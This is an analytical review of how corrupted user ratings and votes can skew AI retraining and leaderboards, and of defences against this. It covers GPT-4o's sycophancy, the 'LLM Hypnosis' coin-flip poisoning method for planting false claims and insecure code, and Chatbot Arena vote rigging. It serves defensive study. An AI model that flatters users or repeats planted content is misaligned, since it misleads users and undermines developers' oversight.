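This could have happened without an attack on ChatGPT, even if every user rated honestly, because a rating records how an answer feels at the time. OpenAI concluded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In Wei and Zhang's terms, immediate appeal was the corrupted reward r̃, and what users would value over time was the genuine reward r. The error was systematic and affected the score of every answer, as the flipped labels did in Wei and Zhang's image experiment. A filter for suspicious accounts would have found nothing to remove, because the skew was in what the rating button measures.

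Before OpenAI released the update, its automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of the ones it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, the small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called that the wrong decision.

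The A/B tests were a weak check on this fault because they measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and so relied partly on the same kind of feedback as the new reward signal. A model that learns to please people in the moment should do well on such tests. The expert testers were the only check without this weakness, and OpenAI overruled them.

How much the ratings contributed is uncertain. The same update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data, and OpenAI wrote that each change "may have played a part". It hasn't published a comparison with a version trained without the ratings. The incident is good evidence that a harmful shift can pass a large company's tests when users' immediate reactions favour it, but weaker evidence about how large an effect ratings have by themselves.

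### Hostile ratings from an ordinary account

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) asked whether a single hostile user could change a model for everyone using only prompts and ratings. Such an attack is harder than the usual preference poisoning because the attacker can't write the answers. Baumgärtner and colleagues' results suggest that selection alone can't spread a statement that the model almost never makes.

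An attacker can put a false statement in the prompt and then reward the model for repeating it. In one example, the attacker wants the model to claim that an imaginary African animal called a wag exists. The prompt tells the model to flip a coin and reply that wags live in the jungle and like apples if it lands heads, or that no such species is recognised if it lands tails. The attacker gives a thumbs up whenever the model produces the false statement. If the company trains on those ratings, the model may learn to make the same claim even when the prompt doesn't mention a coin.

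The coin matters because a good rating can make an answer much more common if the model gives it half the time, but has little effect if the model was already certain to give it. The models followed the instruction fairly well. GPT-5 gave the planted answer 43% of the time, and the two smaller models in the study gave it 47% and 68% of the time.

Hillel and colleagues then trained Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model, on 2,000 rated answers, of which 10% were poisoned. The rest came from a public dataset that stood in for ordinary users' feedback. They tested the trained model with open questions and with questions that made it choose between a true answer and a planted one.

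| Planted content | Planted choice in two-option questions | Planted content in open answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imaginary animal | Rose from 5% to 65% | No effect with up to 5,000 training examples |
| False financial news | Rose from 34% to 81% | No effect with up to 5,000 training examples |
| Insecure code | Rose to 53% | 60% |

The 65% comes from prompts that also included the question "What is a Wag?". With the coin-flip instruction alone, the figure was 51%, about what random guessing would give. The model no longer favored the true answer, but it didn't clearly favor the false one either.

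The gap between the two columns is more important, since real users mostly ask open questions. For the imaginary animal and the false news, the model went back to its old answers even when as many as 40% of the examples were poisoned. When Hillel and colleagues poisoned half of 10,000 examples, 16% of open answers contained the poisoned content. The attack on code, which made the model switch off a security check when connecting to a website, worked much better. Programmers already do this, and the model had probably seen it many times. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening a behaviour the model already knows is easier than overturning a fact, which fits the theory of selection.

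The training method also mattered. Most of the experiments used KTO, which learns from single ratings instead of pairs. With DPO, the figures were only 11% for two-option questions and 5% for open ones. These effects look much weaker than those of KTO, although Hillel and colleagues call them comparable.

They also conclude that the attack's success depends mainly on the number of poisoned ratings, not their share. With 100 poisoned ratings and 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news in 73% of two-option questions. They explain that ordinary feedback on other subjects doesn't counteract the poison. This is plausible for an imaginary animal but less so for the stock market, which real users often ask about.

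Nobody tested this attack on a live product. Hillel and colleagues did all the training offline on models with about 7 billion parameters, and used GPT-5 only to check whether a leading model would follow the coin-flip instruction. They acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they couldn't evaluate. A company might, for example, discard ratings on prompts that dictate the answer, or limit how many ratings it uses from one account. The experiments covered only one round of training. They show that an attacker can use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to manipulate a model trained on unfiltered ratings, but they don't show that ChatGPT or any other commercial assistant is trained that way.

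### Rigged votes on a public leaderboard

Researchers know more about vote manipulation on Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena, then Arena) because the site has published many of its votes. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site then fits a Bradley-Terry score to each model and ranks the models by score. The theory of curation uses the same rule, but applies it to outputs instead of models.

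The anonymity is meant to stop people voting for a favourite, but Huang, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) showed in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* that it doesn't work very well. For most of the models they studied, a simple classifier based on the words in an answer could identify the target model's answers with more than 95% accuracy. They then used records of about 1.7 million past votes to simulate an attacker who votes only when the target model appears.

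| Change in the target's rank | Rigged votes | Prompts the attacker must submit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First to second | 557 | 35,000 |
| Second to first | 696 | 45,000 |
| Fifth to fourth | 322 | 18,000 |
| Fifth to first | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The values in the last column are much larger because the site picks the models, so the attacker has to submit many prompts before the target model appears. Huang and colleagues estimate that the attack would cost about $440 if the site had no safeguards, with nearly all of that spent on building the classifier. But the site did have safeguards, including bot detection, and tens of thousands of prompts from one attacker would be hard to hide.

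Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found a way for an attacker promoting a target model to waste fewer prompts. The site calculates all the scores together, so a vote between two other models can also help the target. For instance, if the target ranks just below model U, a vote against U in any battle brings the target closer to overtaking it. An attacker who can identify every model can therefore use every battle to help the target.

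In simulations with 20,000 rigged battles, this strategy raised target models by about 10 places on average, compared with about 4 for voting only on the target. Targets rose five or six places even when they never appeared in the new battles. Adding 100,000 votes from honest users reduced the gain by one place at most. The gains were mostly in the middle of a list of 129 models, where a target might climb from 92nd to 82nd. Min and colleagues say that hundreds of rigged votes can be enough to improve a ranking, which is consistent with the smaller shifts in the table above, but a rise of 10 places took far more votes.

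The researchers also tried to stop their own attack by discarding votes that went strongly against past results. Even with the strictest filter they tested, the attack still raised the target model by six or seven places. A rigged vote for a slightly weaker model looks much like an honest vote from someone with unusual taste.

Both teams told the site's operators about the problem in August and September 2024, and Huang and colleagues worked with them on countermeasures. The operators said in a note in Huang and colleagues' paper that they knew of no attempt to manipulate the leaderboard. An anonymous forum user has claimed to have rigged votes to win bets on the rankings, but the operators disputed the claim and nobody has verified it.

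Careless votes can also change which model ranks first. According to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*, researchers at MIT and IBM found that removing 2 of 57,477 votes swapped the two highest-ranked models, both versions of GPT-4. In those votes, a leading model had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th, and a language model used as a judge labelled both choices atypical. On MT-bench, which uses expert raters and carefully written questions, the researchers had to remove 92 of 3,355 judgements to change the leader.

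### From votes to training data

When two models are almost tied in a ranking, a handful of votes can reverse their order while barely moving their scores and without changing the models themselves. A single round of training has no such sharp boundary, so a few bad ratings of two nearly equal answers usually shift a model only slightly. Developers therefore can't use the small numbers of votes in these studies to estimate how many bad ratings would spoil a model. Unlike a rigged ranking, errors in training can also affect what a model writes in later rounds.

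Votes on the site can still reach developers. In its September 2025 leaderboard policy, LMArena says it lets companies test unreleased models anonymously and shares conversation data with them to help them improve those models. It doesn't say which companies train on the data or how they check it.

Companies may also test several variants of a model before releasing one. A company that releases the variant with the most votes is curating whole models, and K is the number of variants. In an earlier reply to critics of this practice, Arena promised to mark scores as provisional when a company had tested more than ten models in parallel. It argued that any advantage from picking the luckiest variant soon disappears as new votes come in.

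That addresses the fairness of the ranking, but a company may have chosen its variant by then. If it tests ten equally good variants and each gets 1,000 votes, the site's minimum for a stable rating, a rough calculation suggests that the luckiest will win about 52.4% of its battles by chance. An attacker could give any variant the same lead with about 50 extra votes. Attacks on public rankings needed far more, because these variants have so few votes and differ so little. However, the attacker would have to recognise a model that has no public name, and users lose nothing if the variants are equally good. The attack would harm users only if it promoted a variant they would come to dislike, such as one that flatters them.

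### The lack of reported attacks

None of these company statements and studies describes a competitor or a campaign corrupting the feedback used to retrain a commercial model. They aren't a systematic record of incidents, so someone may have documented a case elsewhere.

People try to influence chatbots by other means. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) discusses a Washington Post investigation of the Ballot Brief, a website that one man built with AI to influence what chatbots tell people about American elections. In the newspaper's tests, ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of its answers to election questions and Microsoft's Copilot in 75%. A chatbot can cite a web page without any ratings or retraining. The site is evidence that people have a motive to manipulate chatbots, but it also suggests why attacks on feedback may be rare. Someone who can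 change a chatbot's answers by publishing web pages has little reason to submit thousands of ratings and wait for the next model.

If attacks on feedback happen, the public might not hear of them. Only the company can see who rated what, and it may prefer not to disclose an attack. It may also fail to detect one, because people paid to submit ratings can look like honest users with unusual taste. The GPT-4o update affected ordinary conversations on every subject, and OpenAI still released it after testing. A shift in how a model describes one brand would be much easier to miss, and a company that noticed it might attribute it to its own training choices.

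Several attacks could occur without any becoming public, even if the rate of exposure were fairly high. If one attack in ten became public, there would be a 59% chance that none of five attacks did.

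## Defences that have been analysed or tested

The simplest defence against corrupted selections is to keep real data in every round of training, because people who select a model's outputs can't change that data. Other defences remove suspicious selections or use training methods that tolerate wrong labels.

### What real data can guarantee

With real data in the mix, the next model is a blend of the real distribution, with weight 1/(1+λ), and the selected outputs, with weight λ/(1+λ). Ferbach and colleagues prove two results about this loop for honest selectors and a first model that matches the real data. One is that in every later round the expected genuine weight exceeds that of the real data by at least

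$$\frac{\lambda}{(1+\lambda)^3}\cdot\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{data}}[e^{r}]}{e^{r_*}}$$

so users keep some of the benefit of selection. The other is that if λ is below 1/(K−1), the model's Kullback-Leibler divergence from the real data never exceeds −log(1−λ(K−1)).

This limit on divergence also holds against hostile selectors, although Ferbach and colleagues state it only for honest ones. It depends only on the fact that one round of selection can multiply an output's share by at most K. If no output is more than c times as common as in the real data, after the next round none is more than (1+λKc)/(1+λ) times as common. Starting from c = 1, this cap rises towards 1/(1−λ(K−1)) and never exceeds it. With 80% real data, a product name that appears in 1% of real answers could reach at most 1.33% of the model's answers if selectors choose between two options, or 4% if they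 choose among four.

The condition on λ requires real data to make up more than half of the training set when K is 2, and more than three-quarters when K is 4. With less real data than that, the argument gives no cap.

Real data make up 1/(1+λ) of each training set, so for any K and λ, no output's share can fall below that fraction of its share in the real data. Attackers therefore can't eliminate the outputs users like best. But the outputs users dislike also remain, so a loop with real data can't be strongly robust unless the real data already consist entirely of users' favourites.

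Ferbach and colleagues point out that the fixed part of the mix can be a stored set of outputs from the first model instead of real data. This would help a developer who is short of clean human data.

### Less damage and less improvement

The example with two outputs, A and B, shows how much real data cost. Users weight A against B at 4 to 1, opponents weight B against A at 4 to 1, and everyone chooses between two options. If half of the real data are As, A's final share p satisfies

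$$p = 0.5 + \lambda\,p(1-p)(2w-1)$$

where w is again the share of mixed pairs that A wins. The table gives the solutions.

| Real data in training | A's final share, no opponents | With 30% opponents | With 80% opponents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 20% | 83% | 70% | 24% |
| 50% | 64% | 56% | 41% |
| 80% | 54% | 51% | 48% |

When half the training data is real, A survives an overwhelming attack that would otherwise eliminate it. But the real data also limits A to 64% when nobody attacks, and to 56% in a case where honest users would have won outright without it.

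Adding real data does not change the corrupted share at which users start to lose here. For any value of λ, A ends above 50% whenever w is above one half.

A more general equation explains the pattern. Let G be the amount by which the expected genuine weight of the selected outputs exceeds that of the model's own outputs. If the loop settles, then at that point

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}[e^{r}] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[e^{r}] = \lambda\,G$$

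This follows from the blend for any K and any mixture of selectors. G is positive if selection helps users and negative if it hurts them, and λ multiplies G in both cases.

Real data have one clear advantage in this example, which is fast recovery. Suppose opponents make 80% of the selections for ten rounds and then leave. Without real data, A falls from 50% to 1.6%, and honest users need nine rounds to bring it back above 50%. When half the data are real, A falls only to 41% and is back above 50% after one round. A developer who expects to detect attacks eventually might accept a weaker model in exchange for faster recovery.

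### An error in Wei and Zhang's lemma

Wei and Zhang analyse real data under corrupted selection in their Lemma 3.4. In the long run, it states,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}[e^{r}] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[e^{r}] + \varphi\,(1+\lambda)\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\min}$$

where Cov_min is the lowest covariance between genuine and corrupted weights in any round. The lemma relies on the faulty Lemma B.2 and inherits its missing division by the average corrupted weight, so adding a constant to r̃ changes the bound without changing anyone's choices.

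The 80% attack with half real data shows the contradiction. The real data have an expected genuine weight of 2.5. If the opponents' weights are 0.001 for A and 0.004 for B, still a 1 to 4 ratio, the covariance never falls below −0.00225. By the lemma, the final expected weight should then be at least 2.496, but the loop settles at 2.24.

With many options, dividing by the average corrupted weight repairs the result:

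$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}[e^{r}] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[e^{r}] + \varphi\,\lambda\,\min_t \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{p_t}(e^{r}, e^{\tilde r})}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{\tilde r}]}$$

The factor is now λ instead of 1+λ, which corrects another error by Wei and Zhang, this one in summing a geometric series. Each round passes on a fraction λ/(1+λ) of the previous effect, and the powers of that fraction, starting with the first, sum to λ.

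Wei and Zhang are right that real data are not enough to defend a loop when the covariance is negative. With 80% opponents, the model stays worse than its data however long honest users keep selecting. But the lemma from which they draw this conclusion can't establish it, because it gives only a lower bound and the true value may be much higher. With 30% opponents, for instance, the covariance is negative in every round and the model still ends up better than its data.

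### Retraining runs with real data

The experimental results match this arithmetic. Ferbach and colleagues also ran their classifier-confidence experiment with two-thirds real data. The classes stayed roughly equally common, whereas they had become increasingly unequal under selection alone. The average reward rose for a while and then levelled off.

Wei and Zhang tested adding real data as a defence against adversarial curation. In their CIFAR-10 runs, real images didn't restore users' preferences. They also tried a harsher attack, in which the attacker flipped half of the preference labels, on a toy dataset of points in eight clusters around a circle. Users liked only the three clusters farthest from a chosen one. A large amount of real data restored all eight clusters, including the five that users didn't like.

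A corrupted reward model made every selection in these runs, so they correspond to the two-output example with 100% opponents, where half real data would keep A at 36%. Neither team compared honest and hostile selection with the same amounts of real data, so the experiments don't measure what a developer gives up for the protection. In theory, a developer gives up more as the protection increases, as in the loops with two models.

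### Filtering out unusual selections

Adding real data dilutes all selections equally, so a developer might prefer to remove only the hostile ones. Wei and Zhang discuss using outlier detection to do this but don't test it. Their attack includes a penalty that keeps the corrupted reward close to the genuine one, partly to evade such filters.

A filter can act on single selections or on whole accounts. Filtering single selections also removes a lot of honest data. In the two-output example, ordinary users pick B over A a fifth of the time. If 10% of selectors are opponents and the developer discards every choice of B, 69% of the discarded choices come from ordinary users.

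Accounts are easier to judge because they have a history. A developer who removes every account that picked B in at least six of ten mixed pairs would remove about 97% of the opponents and only 0.6% of ordinary users. Opponents can avoid removal by picking B just five times out of ten, but then they have no more effect than people who click at random, so A wins with pairs however many opponents there are.

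This looks like a strong defence, but it depends on the developer knowing beforehand that A is the right answer. The filter would also remove 97% of any honest minority that prefers B by 4 to 1. When selectors choose from many options, a minority with that preference making 30% of the selections would normally keep B at 17% of the outputs, but after filtering B would disappear. No experiment seems to have measured this loss in practice.

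Real opponents can also hide more easily than those in the example. They can agree with everyone else on most subjects and skew their choices only on one brand or topic, where each account has few recorded choices. Filters also failed to stop the simulated vote-rigging on Chatbot Arena.

### Correcting for a known error rate

Some training methods keep every comparison and adjust for the share that is probably wrong. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) derives such a correction for labels that flip at random with a known probability ε below one half.

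Let L₊ be the DPO loss on a pair with its true label, and L₋ the loss with the label reversed. Across random flips, the loss on the recorded label averages (1−ε)L₊ + εL₋. The loss on the opposite of the recorded label averages (1−ε)L₋ + εL₊. Multiply the first average by 1−ε and the second by ε, then subtract, and the L₋ terms cancel. What remains is (1−2ε)L₊. The corrected loss is therefore

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(\text{recorded}) - \varepsilon\,L(\text{reversed})}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

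and on average it equals the loss on clean labels.

Chowdhury and colleagues prove that, for a simplified class of models, flipping labels at rate ε multiplies the error bound by 1/(1−2ε). To reach the same bound as with clean labels, a developer needs about 1/(1−2ε)² times as much data, which is 2.8 times as much at a 20% flip rate and 25 times as much at 40%. The factor 1−2ε equals J, the earlier measure of the training signal from an unreliable verifier, when both of the verifier's error rates are ε.

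The correction was tested on GPT-2, which was trained to write positive film reviews from 10,000 comparisons with 40% of the labels flipped at random. A separate sentiment model supplied the true reward. Training on clean labels gave an average reward of 0.99.

| Training method, 40% of labels flipped | Average reward |
| --- | --- |
| DPO | 0.88 |
| DPO with a "conservative" loss | 0.83 |
| DPO with the corrected loss | 0.99 |
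| Reward model and reinforcement learning | 0.78 |
| The same, with a conservative loss | 0.87 |
| The same, with the corrected loss | 0.94 |

The conservative loss, an older approach, gives the reversed label a small weight in each preference pair. This makes the model less confident about every pair, whereas the correction aims to recover the strength of the original preferences.

The conditions of the film-review test favoured the correction, because the flips were random and the researchers knew the rate. The true rate is unknown for Anthropic's conversation data, so they tried four values and got the best results with 10%. At that setting, the correction raised Llama-2-7B's win rate by 51% over the starting model, compared with 46% for ordinary DPO and 39% for the conservative loss.

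### Why the correction fails against targeted flips

Random flips weaken a preference without reversing it. If users truly prefer one answer a fraction f* of the time, the recorded fraction is f = ε + (1−2ε)f*, which is on the same side of one half. The correction inverts this formula:

$$f^* - \tfrac12 = \frac{f-\tfrac12}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Correcting for a flip rate moves every recorded preference further from 50% without changing which option has the majority. If an attacker has reversed the majority on some topic, the correction makes the false majority larger. Suppose praise for a brand wins 60% of the recorded comparisons only because of targeted flips. A developer who corrects for a 30% flip rate would conclude that users prefer the praise 75% of the time.

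Using the true overall rate doesn't help either. In the earlier brand example, where 301 flips were enough, that rate is 0.03%, so correcting for it changes almost nothing.

The same conclusion follows from the gradients. In Chowdhury and colleagues' analysis, the correction adds ε/(1−2ε) to the weight of every training pair, so a flipped pair pushes the model harder in the wrong direction than it would under plain DPO. Correctly labelled pairs outnumber flipped ones when the flips are random, but not on a topic where an attacker has flipped most of the labels.

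This extra weight does not shrink, even when the model already agrees with a label. A flexible model that trains on each pair separately can therefore lower the corrected loss without limit by becoming more certain of the recorded labels, including the wrong ones. The proof avoids this by bounding the size of the model's parameters, and a developer would need a similar constraint.

### Later methods for noisy labels

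*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) drops the earlier assumption that all comparisons have the same error rate and lets the rate depend on the example. This is more realistic, since people probably make more mistakes when two answers are hard to compare. In principle, the method could also represent an attack on one topic, but it would need information beyond the labels to distinguish the attack from honest votes. For example, a topic with 501 votes for praise and 499 against looks the same whether all the votes are honest or 301 of them were flipped.

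*CompassDPO* (2026) limits how strongly, and in which direction, each small batch of comparisons can pull the model. In its tests on safety preferences with up to 30% random label flips, every method got worse as the flips increased. The corrected and conservative losses slowed the decline, but it was still noticeable. CompassDPO outperformed the best older method, Dr. DPO from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), at every flip rate. The Dr. DPO paper also reports that when poorer answers entered the fine-tuning data used before DPO, the final model was worse even though the preference data hadn't changed, a problem that no label correction can fix.

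A third approach, in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026), gives full weight to every comparison consistent with the model and less to those that contradict it. The language model's win rate didn't fall as the share of flipped labels rose from 10% to 30%. The method also beat ordinary DPO on the unflipped labels, perhaps because those labels already contained mistakes.

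The proof covers a simpler model and requires a first fit that already points in the right direction. In a retraining loop, an attacker tries to change that direction. If one round of bad selections got through, the next model's preferences would conflict with honest users' comparisons, and the method would give those comparisons less weight. It would also discount a minority's preferences whenever the model had learned the majority's. The published tests cover a single round of training, so they don't show whether this happens.

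### Error bounds against chosen flips

In research on corruption-robust learning, an attacker can change any comparisons up to some limit. Guarantees are harder to obtain under this assumption, because part of the error doesn't shrink as the dataset grows. Suppose users prefer answer A to answer B in either 52% or 48% of comparisons, and an attacker can flip 2% of the labels. In both cases the attacker can bring the recorded share to exactly 50%. No method could then tell which answer users prefer, even with unlimited data.

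That does users little harm if they are nearly indifferent, but the same 2% is enough to reverse every label on a topic that makes up 2% of the data. Error bounds therefore depend on how well the comparisons cover the outputs the model might produce.

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) presents methods with proven guarantees under several assumptions about data coverage. The methods first learn a reward model and a confidence set, which is the range of rewards that could be true given the data and the possible corruption. They then choose the policy that does best under pessimistic assumptions about which of these rewards is correct.

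In the brand example, suppose up to 301 of the 1,000 relevant labels could be wrong. Praise won 501 of the recorded comparisons, so the true number of wins could be anywhere from 200 to 802. A cautious developer whose model gives neutral answers by default would keep that default. But the same caution would hold back an unusual but excellent output until many people had compared it with others. In a retraining loop, such outputs start out rare and would have trouble becoming common.

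Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, remove the preference pairs that could do the most damage if their labels had been flipped. They study models whose log-probabilities are weighted sums of fixed features, apart from a normalising term. Flipping the label of pair i then shifts its contribution to the training gradient by βv_i, where v_i is the difference between the two answers' features. The size of this shift, s_i = β‖v_i‖, does not depend on the observed label or the model's current parameters. A developer can therefore rank all pairs by potential damage before training, without guessing which ones are corrupted.

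If the attacker can flip at most m of the N labels, the method removes the m pairs with the largest s_i. Write s₍ⱼ₎ for the j-th largest value. Yang and colleagues prove that the remaining error in the gradient, compared with DPO on all the clean data, is at most

$$\frac{1}{N}\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{m}s_{(j)} + m\,s_{(m+1)}\Big) + \frac{m\,s_{(m+1)}}{N-m}$$

The first part of the bound covers the honest information lost by trimming, and the second covers the flips that survive it. The bound also translates into limits on how far the trained model can drift.

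The bound for the trimmed data is never better than the worst case with no defence. Without a defence, m flips can shift the gradient by at most the sum of the m largest s_i, divided by N, and the bound's first term already includes this amount. If all pairs have equal impact s and the attacker flips 30% of them, the undefended error is at most 0.30s, while the trimming bound is 1.03s. A tighter version of the bound uses the actual effect of trimming on clean data, but a developer would need the clean labels to calculate it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the theory doesn't rank the methods.

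The case for trimming thus rests on their experiments. They flipped 30% of 160,000 training comparisons from Reddit and measured how far each model ended up from one trained on clean labels. When the attacker flipped the highest-impact pairs, trimming cut this distance from 0.155 to 0.018. This attack is the easiest for trimming to counter, because trimming removes those pairs.

A targeted attack, which chose flips to steer the model towards a particular goal, was much harder to stop. Yang and colleagues combined trimming with a penalty for moving away from the starting parameters. The distance was 0.118, 9% lower than the 0.130 for the penalty alone. A version that reduces the weight of high-impact pairs instead of removing them lowered the distance by 5%.

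With fewer flips, losing honest data to the defence could do more harm than the attack. The developer must also choose the limit m without knowing the true number of flips. If m is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and if it is too high, the defence discards good comparisons. The main experiments used a simple model on fixed text features, so the benefit for a full language model is uncertain.

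### Measures that still need testing

The theory suggests some easier changes to how a developer collects selections, but nobody appears to have tested them against hostile selectors over repeated rounds of retraining.

One defence is to show fewer options per choice. This makes rare outputs harder for opponents to promote, but it slows the improvement that honest curation produces and can deprive a legitimate minority of its preferred output. When training also includes real data, showing fewer options lowers the limit on how common an output can become. A useful experiment would run the same image loop with two, four and sixteen options, keep the hostile share fixed, and track rare outputs as well as the average reward.

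Limiting each account's influence would make large attacks harder. Suppose 100,000 ordinary users make ten selections each, and an attacker has 200 accounts that make 2,000 each. The attacker then controls 29% of the selections. If the developer counts at most 20 per account, the attacker's share falls to 0.4%, and the attacker would need 20,000 accounts to get back to 29%. The amount of protection depends on how hard it is to open accounts.

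A general limit on votes per account does little against an attack on one subject. In the brand example, an attacker who adds votes instead of flipping labels needs 601 votes to give praise the majority, which takes 31 accounts at 20 votes each. Counting only one vote per account on each topic would raise the number of accounts needed to 601, though the developer would first have to decide what counts as a topic.

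The third measure is to check every round against a separate sample of trusted preferences. Before retraining, a panel of verified users could compare selected outputs with random outputs from the same model. If the panel prefers the selected outputs, the selections are probably helping. If not, the developer can discard the batch.

In the two-output example with equal numbers of As and Bs, such a panel would prefer the selected output 54.5% of the time under honest selection, counting ties as half. This falls to 51.8% with 30% opponents and to 47.3% with 80%. About 2,700 comparisons would be enough to distinguish 47.3% from an even split with reasonable confidence. A large company could afford that, but a random sample that size would include only two or three comparisons on a subject found in 0.1% of outputs. The panel would therefore need extra comparisons on sensitive topics and on rare,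 highly rated outputs, which selectors can eliminate while the average still rises.

Panel members must also judge what users will value later, because immediate reactions misled OpenAI about its GPT-4o update. If the developer draws the panel at random from verified users, honest minorities will appear in roughly their true proportions, and a few hundred hired clickers will hardly appear, however many selections they make.
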